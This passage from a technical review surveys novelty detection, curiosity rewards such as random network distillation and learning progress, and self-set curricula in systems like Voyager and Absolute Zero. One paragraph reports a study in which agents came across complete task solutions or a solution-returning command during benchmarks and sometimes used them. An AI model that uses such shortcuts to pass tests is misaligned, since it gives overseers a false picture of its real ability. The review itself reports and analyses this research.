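Li and colleagues think that better formulas will not solve the problem, because a classifier's probabilities measure how sure it is about which known label to assign, while a detector has to determine whether the input is of a kind the classifier was not trained on. A photograph of a dog and a ball, for example, is ambiguous but familiar. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, familiar pictures with several valid labels were hard to tell from new classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error, accepting unfamiliar pictures as familiar, was worse. Across 14 networks, scores based on logits, including the energy, missed over 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

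Features have a related weakness, because training doesn't push a network to learn distinctions it doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also tested the usual remedies. One is to add an "anything else" class. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Training the network to give uncertain predictions for a large set of outliers helped with most new classes, but lowered accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than ten percentage points. Larger models help,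 but even the largest one they tried, trained on internet-scale data, left an error of over 5% on new classes similar to ImageNet's that no detector using its features could remove. *ICONIC-444* (2026) likewise found that detectors based on CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, did poorly on specialised industrial pictures.

Bayes' rule shows what an ideal detector would have to work out:

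$$\frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \times \frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

A generative model estimates only p(x | familiar). The detector would also need estimates of what new things look like, p(x | new), and how common they are, P(new).

### What familiar data cannot teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether any method could make up for the missing information. A problem counts as learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error as its training data grow, in every situation under consideration. They write the error as

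$$R^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\, R^{\text{in}} + \alpha\, R^{\text{out}}$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on familiar inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ the error on new ones, and α the share of inputs that are new.

The difficulty is easiest to see when familiar and new data overlap. Suppose a blurry shape could be either a known dog or an unknown fox, and the detector must label it familiar or new. Calling it familiar causes fewer errors if foxes are rare, but more if they are common. The best choice depends on α, which no amount of training on dogs can reveal. Fang and colleagues prove that if every combination of familiar and new data is possible, no algorithm can learn to detect novelty in this sense.

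Even when the groups don't overlap, a second impossibility result applies if the family of possible detectors has limited complexity but can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures of a fixed size meet this condition, but there are so many possible pictures that the guarantee may have little practical value.

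Detection is still learnable when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, which fits the success of detectors on easy benchmarks. The theory rules out a detector that works everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the limits to AUROC, which does not depend on α, so not knowing how common novelties are cannot be the only obstacle. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider this theory too pessimistic, because detectors work reasonably well in practice. Under a weaker definition of learnability, they turn several of the negative results into positive ones.

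### Rare novelties and false alarms

Even a good detector can be nearly useless where novelties are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is new, and that a detector catches 95% of new inputs but also raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, it would produce these results:

| | New | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| No alarm | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

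Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms are real, or 1.9%. For every new guest it detected, a hotel robot working under these conditions would ask the names of about 53 guests it had already met. With the miss rate of over 60% that Li and colleagues measured, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common novelties are. If one person in five at the hotel is new, 83% of the same detector's alarms are real. Where novelties are rare, reducing false alarms helps most. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, about half of the alarms would be real. Adding a second check with the original detector's error rates would raise the share from 1.9% to 27%, but only if the two checks made their mistakes independently. Checks on two photographs of a guest taken in the same bad light would not be independent.

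AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares one familiar input with one new input, however rare new inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are real. SOLA's relevance module could screen out some false alarms, but a returning guest whom the robot fails to recognise is still a human with luggage and will pass the relevance test.

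### Language models

It is hard to specify which inputs are out-of-distribution for a large language model. Its training data cover an enormous range of text, and how familiar a question's wording is doesn't reliably indicate whether the model can answer it. A question about yesterday's local election may resemble thousands in the training data, even though the data don't contain the answer. A badly misspelled question about the capital of France may be easy to answer despite looking unlike anything in the data. Researchers therefore mostly test whether a model can detect that its answer is unreliable.

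One method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic uncertainty* (2023). The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and then groups the answers by meaning. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" go into the same group. If p(c) is the share of probability in group c, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

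If nine out of ten answers give 1932 and one gives 1930, the entropy is about 0.33. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five different years, it is 1.61, and the model is probably guessing. Counting differently worded sentences as different answers would make the model look uncertain even when it keeps giving the same year. The method cannot detect a falsehood the model has learned well, because the model will repeat the same wrong year each time.

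Asking the model to state its confidence takes less compute. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), for example, prompts the model for a whole number from 0 to 100. The number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 80 are right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier findings that stated confidence tracks accuracy to some extent, but that models become overconfident on particularly difficult tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

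The model can also abstain, or decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) points to one possible reason. Reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. If so, part of the problem is how training has taught models to use this signal, and a self-directed learner might do better by using the signal than by relying on the model's written answer.

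Models can also abstain too often. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites research in which models trained on human feedback refused questions they could have answered, but confidently answered unanswerable ones. In another study it cites, models with 7 billion weights that had been trained to abstain sometimes did so better than models ten times as large.

The way answers are scored affects whether a model guesses or declines to answer. If a correct answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, a model can only gain by guessing. The AA-Omniscience index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. A guess with probability p of being right then adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

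*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models scored above zero on its test when it came out in November 2025. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it answered 81% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining to answer. That comes to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100.

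Scores have since risen a great deal. Gemini 4 Carbon leads a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Much of the gain comes from greater factual knowledge. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but the index is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must answer about 22 questions in 100 wrongly and decline only about 10. Gemini 4 Carbon is better at declining questions it would get wrong. Its accuracy is no higher than Fable's, so it can give at most about 14 wrong answers per 100. These figures measure factual recall and do not show how well a model would notice that it lacks a skill.

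### Learning classes one after another

Detecting novelty is also a condition for remembering old classes and new ones side by side. In class-incremental learning, a system learns classes in batches, or tasks, and must then sort inputs from any of them without being told which task an input belongs to. Suppose it learns cats and dogs first, then cars and lorries. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the probability of a class into two factors:

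$$P(\text{cat}) = P(\text{cat} \mid \text{first task}) \times P(\text{first task})$$

If the system assigns only a 60% probability that a picture shows an animal, and a 98% probability that the animal, if there is one, is a cat and not a dog, the probability of "cat" is about 59%.

They prove that good detection for each task is necessary. Suppose a system gives the correct class a probability of at least 90%. Adding up its probabilities for cats and dogs, the classes in the first task, yields a detector for that task. For a picture of a cat, the sum is at least 90%. For a picture of a car, at least 90% goes to "car", so the sum is at most 10% and the detector correctly rejects the picture. Every good class-incremental learner therefore contains a good OOD detector for each task, whether or not its designers built one. They also prove the converse. Given good detectors and good sorting within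 each task, a system can scale the detectors' outputs to add up to one, then multiply each by the class probabilities within its task to get a good overall classifier.

The theorem is about the finished classifier, so it does not explain how to train one without forgetting. It also requires less detection ability than a self-directed learner needs. The detector for animals only has to reject cars and lorries, which the system has also learned, and not a tractor, which it has never encountered. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) calls rejecting the learned classes closed-world detection and rejecting new ones open-world detection. The limits Fang and colleagues found still matter for the closed-world case, because the proof in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) that class-incremental learning is possible depends on assuming that OOD detection is learnable.

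Learning new tasks also makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *TOOD* (2026) explains that each new task adds outputs to the classifier and moves the boundary between known and unknown. After the system has learned to recognise lorries, for example, the detector should stop flagging pictures of them as unfamiliar. The logits for older classes may also have shifted in scale. A threshold that engineers set before the update may then be wrong. TOOD recovers some of the lost performance by recalibrating the scores for each task.

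## How can a system judge what is worth learning?

A hotel robot's novelty detector might flag a new guest, a newspaper in a language the robot cannot read, and the pattern of raindrops on a window, without ranking them. The robot will need to recognise the guest tomorrow, but the newspaper is probably beyond its abilities, and the raindrop pattern will never recur. SOLA handles this with a relevance module built around a job that people have set. A system with more freedom to choose what it learns needs a score that is high for material worth studying. Researchers usually provide this score as an intrinsic reward, which the system maximises like any other reward.

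### Prediction error

The simplest intrinsic reward is the size of the system's own mistakes. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error directly as a reward, which Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, call the original formulation of curiosity. If the system expects its action to lead to the state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ and actually finds itself in $s_{t+1}$, the reward is

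$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Once the system can predict what an action does, the action earns nothing and the system has to look elsewhere.

With camera images, much of the error comes from details that don't matter, such as leaves moving in the wind. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore predict a list of features φ(s) instead of the image itself. A network learns these features from a side task, which is to work out from two successive images what action the agent took between them. Leaves are no help with that, so the features should leave them out. The reward is the error in predicting the next features:

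$$r_t = \lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received no reward for playing well, but those using the features of Pathak and colleagues still scored higher than random agents in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a long game produces complicated patterns of bricks, while losing brings back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore learned to avoid losing. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

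Burda and colleagues attribute part of this success to game designers, who arrange games so that players find new things as they make progress. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored lower than agents that acted at random.

### The noisy television

A prediction can be wrong because the system has not learned enough yet, or because there is nothing to learn. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Uncertainty about television static is purely aleatoric, since no amount of watching makes the next frame predictable. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can therefore collect reward indefinitely by staying in front of the screen, which is known as the noisy-television problem.

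Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment. They built a virtual maze of nine rooms, put the agent in the room furthest from the goal, and gave it one point for getting there. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. The features of Pathak and colleagues offered little protection, because the agent's own action now changed the picture.

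Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoids the problem by making the system predict something that always has a definite answer. It uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and the predictor $\hat{f}$ learns to reproduce the target's output for the observations x that the agent has made. The reward is the predictor's error:

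$$r(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target's output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same image. The predictor's error is low on images like those it was trained on and high on others, so the error measures novelty. Coin flips stop earning reward because both sides of the coin soon become familiar.

The method did well in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of actions apart. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues believe theirs was the first method to beat the average human score in the game without human demonstrations or access to its internal state.

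According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the method depends on initialising the random network properly, and its reward fades as the predictor gets better at generalising. A screen that keeps showing different pictures can also stay novel for a long time. More fundamentally, the reward measures whether the agent has seen something similar before, not whether it has understood anything.

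### Information gain

Information gain measures learning more directly. The system keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses θ about how its environment works, and the reward is the amount by which a new observation s changes that distribution:

$$IG = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h, s) \, \log \frac{p(\theta \mid h, s)}{p(\theta \mid h)}$$

Here h is everything the system observed earlier. If the observation leaves every probability as it was, the gain is zero. The idea goes back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove how it is related to surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened:

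$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{expected information gain} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a button either always rings a bell or never does, and the system considers both equally likely. The first press has an expected surprise of one bit, the same as a flip of a fair coin. The whole bit from the button is information gain, because one press shows whether the button rings the bell, and later presses are no longer surprising. The coin keeps producing one bit of surprise at every flip, but all of it is noise, so the system never learns anything from it.

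The drawback is the amount of computation. A system can list two hypotheses about a button, but it cannot list every way a building or a software project might work. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) used an approximation based on a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. The method explored significantly better than simple heuristics in simulated control tasks. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) consider that such methods need too much computation to scale easily to camera images and robotics.

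### Active learning

In active learning, the system chooses which examples to have labelled or which experiments to run. The best question x is the one whose answer y has the largest expected information gain:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, H(y \mid x, h) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H(y \mid x, \theta) \,\big]$$

H is entropy, or expected surprise. The first term is the system's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. For example, suppose a material's melting point is equally likely to be any of 128 temperature settings. If the system always tests the middle of the remaining settings, each test rules out half of them, so seven tests are enough. Working up from the lowest setting would take about 64 tests on average.

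A common shortcut is to leave out the second term and ask about whatever is most uncertain. Elmoznino and colleagues show how this can fail, using a system that had to learn an unknown function by measuring it at points it chose. The points lay on a checkerboard where measurements were noisy on some squares and accurate on others. When rewarded for surprise, the system learned the function less well than one that chose points at random, because surprise was highest on the noisy squares. Rewarding learning progress worked as well as training the system directly on how well it knew the function at the end.

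In the code-breaking game Mastermind, seeking surprise worked about as well as the other methods until the researchers made some of the feedback random. It then did worse than chance. Seeking surprise is therefore a reasonable shortcut when every question has a definite answer.

Even with the full formula, the quality of the choice depends on the model that computes it. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that a model trained on randomly collected data becomes less reliable on the unusual data that an active learner seeks out. Active learning also requires someone to label the examples, or a way to run the experiments.

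### Learning progress

Learning progress rewards a fall in the error instead of the error itself. Schmidhuber (1991) proposed this in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, in which the controller looks for situations where it expects to learn something. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, developed the idea into a method for robots called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. If $e_t(k)$ is the system's average error on activity k at time t, its progress over a period Δ is

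$$LP_t(k) = e_{t-\Delta}(k) - e_t(k)$$

Suppose a system can study three sources. It has mastered the first, the second is pure noise, and it is getting better at predicting the third.

| Source | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.1** |

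Given a choice between noise and a source it can learn to predict, a system that maximises prediction error chooses the noise and stays there, because the noise never becomes predictable. If the system maximises learning progress instead, it chooses the learnable source and moves on when its error there stops falling, since its reward then drops to zero. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tested this method on a real robot. The robot focused on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable, and its activities grew more complex without anyone arranging their order.

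In practice, the system has to estimate its true error. Suppose the noise is a fair coin, and the system compares its error rate over 25 guesses with its rate over the previous 25. Luck alone will produce an apparent improvement of more than 0.1 about a quarter of the time, which would make the coin look better than the learnable source. With 1,000 guesses in each group, this would almost never happen, but collecting them takes much longer.

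Learning progress is also measured from past attempts, so there is none to measure on an activity the system has never tried or has not yet succeeded at. Designers therefore usually make the system choose at random some of the time.

In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues chose not to reward improvement in prediction because measuring it took a lot of computation. Hou and colleagues need less computation because they use a second network to estimate how large the model's prediction error was before its last update. The reward is this estimate minus the current error. They tested this method on a simulated car in a valley, measuring how many combinations of position and speed the car reached. In a noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and produced random readings.

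| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with the features of Pathak and colleagues | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hurt the learning-progress reward least, but two other rewards led to wider exploration when there was no noise. The lead of learning progress over model disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely.

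Elmoznino and colleagues use a sequence model that learns in context, without updating its weights. They measure how much better the model predicts later observations when a given observation is in its context than when that observation is masked. They prove that this difference approaches true information gain over a long series of separate experiments. The proof does not extend to environments where each state depends on the last, such as a building that a robot walks through. In those environments, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every case.

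### MAGELLAN

Measurement gets harder as the number of things to learn grows. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to carry out instructions in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Of the 25,000 goals they gave it, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something the model needed. For example, it can't raise a lion without water to grow plants first. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved raising carnivores, the hardest task.

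The agent had 500,000 attempts in total, or 20 per goal if spread evenly, which is too few to measure progress on each goal separately. Testing every goal at regular intervals would also be impractical, since 20 rounds with one attempt per goal would take as many attempts as the training itself. In earlier methods, experts sorted the goals into groups to deal with this problem.

MAGELLAN instead learns to predict the agent's competence. A language model turns the description of a goal g into a list of numbers, and a small network turns these into C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will succeed. After each attempt, training adjusts both. Goals with similar meanings end up with similar numbers, so success in growing one plant also raises the estimate for other plants. MAGELLAN keeps older versions of the estimator and computes

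$$ALP_t(g) = \lvert C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g) \rvert$$

where N is the number of updates between the two versions. If the estimate for a goal rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the result is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. It picks goals in proportion to this number, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% during training.

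With MAGELLAN, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category of possible goals. No other method did so without using groups of goals defined by experts. One method that used these groups learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, so random exploration seldom chose them. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal.

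MAGELLAN was less useful when there was no progress to generalise from. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals after the agent had stopped improving, the method with expert groups found something new to learn faster than MAGELLAN did. They caution against applying their results to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used a model with only 248 million weights in a controlled environment. People had written the goals and the test for success, so the agent decided only which goals to practise.

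*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests refining how progress is measured by assessing the agent's performance after it has had time to adapt to a goal, instead of immediately. This would suit agents that learn quickly within a task, but the paper leaves testing it to future work.

### Are language-model agents curious?

Most language-model agents have no such signal. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should call an agent curious only if it does four things. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes during the task, choose actions for what it expects to learn from them, and keep the improvement after the observations have left its context. For open-ended curiosity, it must also decide for itself what to predict.

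By this standard, making a model produce more varied answers is not curiosity, even though some training methods go by that name. Those methods base the reward on the model's own text, not on anything in the environment. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning in context may satisfy the first two conditions, but ordinary agents still choose actions to complete their task, not to learn.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They tested agents in environments that contained complete solutions to the tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the full solution in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have avoided the command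 because it looked like cheating, so a lack of curiosity may not fully explain the gap.

A few systems come closer to judging what is worth learning. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which keeps hypotheses about its environment in plain language and looks for observations that contradict them. It worked best when rewarded for prediction error. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery has a language model rate its belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The more the belief changes, the more the system explores related hypotheses. It chooses its own questions, but only about datasets that people have supplied.

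### Who decides what matters

These signals measure how much a system can learn, but not whether the knowledge is useful. For example, an assistant that handles a company's invoices could get steadily better at predicting which fonts its suppliers will use, since the pattern is learnable and free of noise, but this would waste the company's money.

The usual remedy is to add the two kinds of reward together:

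$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The weight β determines how much curiosity counts. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and could collect 0.05 points of curiosity reward at each of 100 steps by wandering. Wandering is worth 5 points if β = 1, which leaves the agent little reason to finish, but only 0.05 points if β = 0.01. Burda and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in preliminary tests on five Atari games with rare rewards, and curiosity improved the score in four of them.

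*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that encouraging language-model agents to explore too much can lead to varied behaviour unrelated to the task. Amayuelas and colleagues regard the balance as an open problem for agents that act through free text and software tools. The formula also needs a task reward, so someone must already have specified what matters. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that even without a task reward, methods of this kind rely on a signal that engineers designed to define what counts as progress.

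### Can a language model judge what is interesting?

Some researchers hope that a language model can fill this gap. Its training text is full of people's opinions about what is interesting or important, so it may recognise a worthwhile goal without a formula. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six. The study compared 175 people with five models, each run 50 times.

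People usually worked through the potions and then rehearsed the recipes they had found. They guessed correctly in 40% of rounds and scored 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game, but their scores dropped sharply on the test because they had kept brewing potions they had already solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored widely and got nearly everything right on the test, so poor goal selection is not inherent in language models. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the drop for GPT-5 and Qwen3 but did not remove it.

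Newer models have replaced all of these, but Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions with GPT-5.4. They point out that matching human choices is not always desirable. The test scores are therefore more informative than the comparison with people, because they show that some models chose goals that taught them little.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) reports a clearer failure with Motif, a method that trains a reward model on a language model's preferences between two stretches of behaviour. Motif had worked in Crafter, a survival game where losing health is bad and collecting resources is good whatever the player's goal. In the new setting, the language model was not told the goal and had no such clues. It still referred to specific tasks in 78.8% of its answers, sometimes inventing them. The reward model predicted the language model's preferences correctly 50.2% of the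 time, no better than chance.

These results suggest that a language model can judge what is worthwhile when the aim is fairly obvious, as it is in Crafter. The invoice assistant could probably work out that tax codes matter more than fonts, but it could not work out from general knowledge whether the company would rather have it learn to detect fraud or to process invoices faster.

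## How can a system set its own tasks and their order?

A system that sets its own tasks has to produce the goals and the test for success, both of which people wrote for MAGELLAN. It also needs a curriculum, the order in which it learns the tasks.

### What a goal consists of

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "end") if it generates its own goals and learns to achieve them. They define a goal g as a pair:

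$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

Here $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal, and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm that pushes a ball around a table, $z_g$ could be a target position for the ball, and $R_g$ could be minus the ball's distance from that target. The description can also be a picture or a sentence such as "find a red object", which many different situations would satisfy.

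Rewards for surprise, novelty or information gain depend on what an agent finds out, and involve no goals. An autotelic agent is rewarded for achieving goals it has set itself. A robot that seeks surprises might push a ball all over a table and still be unable to put it anywhere in particular. If it practises moving the ball to positions it has chosen, it learns skills it can reuse.

The table example is easy because any pair of coordinates is a new goal and a ruler can measure success. With goals in ordinary language, a system can still generate any number of them, but it may have no reliable $R_g$. Many of the goals will also be impossible or too easy.

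### Keeping tasks at the edge of ability

Automatic curriculum learning refers to methods that adapt tasks to a learner's abilities. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) surveys them. According to *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), an autotelic agent would ideally move from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered everything achievable.

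One approach pairs the learner with a teacher program that generates levels of a game. The teacher looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the learner's score. Regret is zero on levels the learner has mastered and on impossible levels, where even a perfect player would score nothing. But computing regret requires knowing a perfect player's score, so researchers estimate it. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that common estimates tracked the learner's success rate instead of its regret. As a result, learners spent much of their practice on levels they had already mastered.

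Rutherford and colleagues trained on levels that the learner sometimes solves. If p is its success rate on a level, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) defines the level's learnability as

$$p(1-p)$$

which is zero at both extremes and highest at p = 0.5.

Language models need tasks of intermediate difficulty for a more mechanical reason. A widely used training method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

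$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the comparison gives no direction for improvement. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) therefore drops tasks with either result.

This also throws away tasks that the model could learn with help. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps software repair tasks that the learner always fails if a teacher model can do them reliably. The learner first imitates the teacher's solutions, then practises the tasks it has begun to solve. Its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, 2.6 points higher than without a teacher. The drawback is that the learner depends on another model.

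### Voyager: proposing tasks in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that used a language model to write its curriculum. It played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. In each round, Voyager prompted GPT-4 with the overall aim of "discovering as many diverse things as possible", the state of the game, and the tasks it had completed or failed, and GPT-4 replied with the next task.

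GPT-4 then wrote a short program to carry out the task. Voyager ran it and sent back any error messages or hints from the game, such as a message that it needed two more planks. After at most four rounds of corrections, Voyager requested a different task. A second copy of GPT-4 checked whether each attempt had succeeded. If so, Voyager stored the program in a skill library, from which it could retrieve the five most relevant programs for a later task. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything Voyager learned was in its stored programs and its record of past tasks.

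Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier language-model agents. With tasks in random order, it found 93% fewer, because many were too difficult before it had learned the skills they required. Without the second copy of GPT-4, it found 73% fewer. The skill library also helped in a new world where Voyager started with no items. It made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average, while a version without the library succeeded twice and took 36.

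GPT-4's general knowledge made this curriculum possible, but that knowledge was sometimes wrong about Minecraft. Voyager sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. The judge also made mistakes, such as not counting a piece of spider string as evidence that Voyager had beaten a spider.

### Absolute Zero: writing and solving coding tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with a Python interpreter and trained the model's weights on tasks the model wrote itself. The same model writes the tasks as proposer and attempts them as solver.

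Each task is based on a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] produces 12. In one type of task, the solver has to predict the output. In another, it has to find an input that produces 12, such as [1, 2, 3] or [6]. In the third, it gets a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on examples it has not seen.

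The proposer sees several of its earlier tasks and must write one that differs from them. Python runs each new program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times. This output becomes the answer key, so nobody has to write one. The first program in the collection returned its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues report that the model could have started without it.

The solver earns a point for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate p over several attempts:

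$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Success rate | Absolute Zero's reward | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer 1.8 times as much for a task that the solver gets right 10% of the time as for one it gets right half the time. This encourages the proposer to write the hardest tasks that the solver can still occasionally manage. Learnability would encourage it to aim for a success rate of one half, since a task with a 10% success rate scores only about a third as much as one with a 50% rate. Learnability also gives the same score to a task that the solver nearly always gets right as to one it nearly always gets wrong.

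The difference is smaller in practice, because the system can only estimate the success rate. If the solver's true rate is 10% and it makes eight attempts, it will fail all of them 43% of the time, and the proposer will get nothing. The proposer's average reward over n attempts is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

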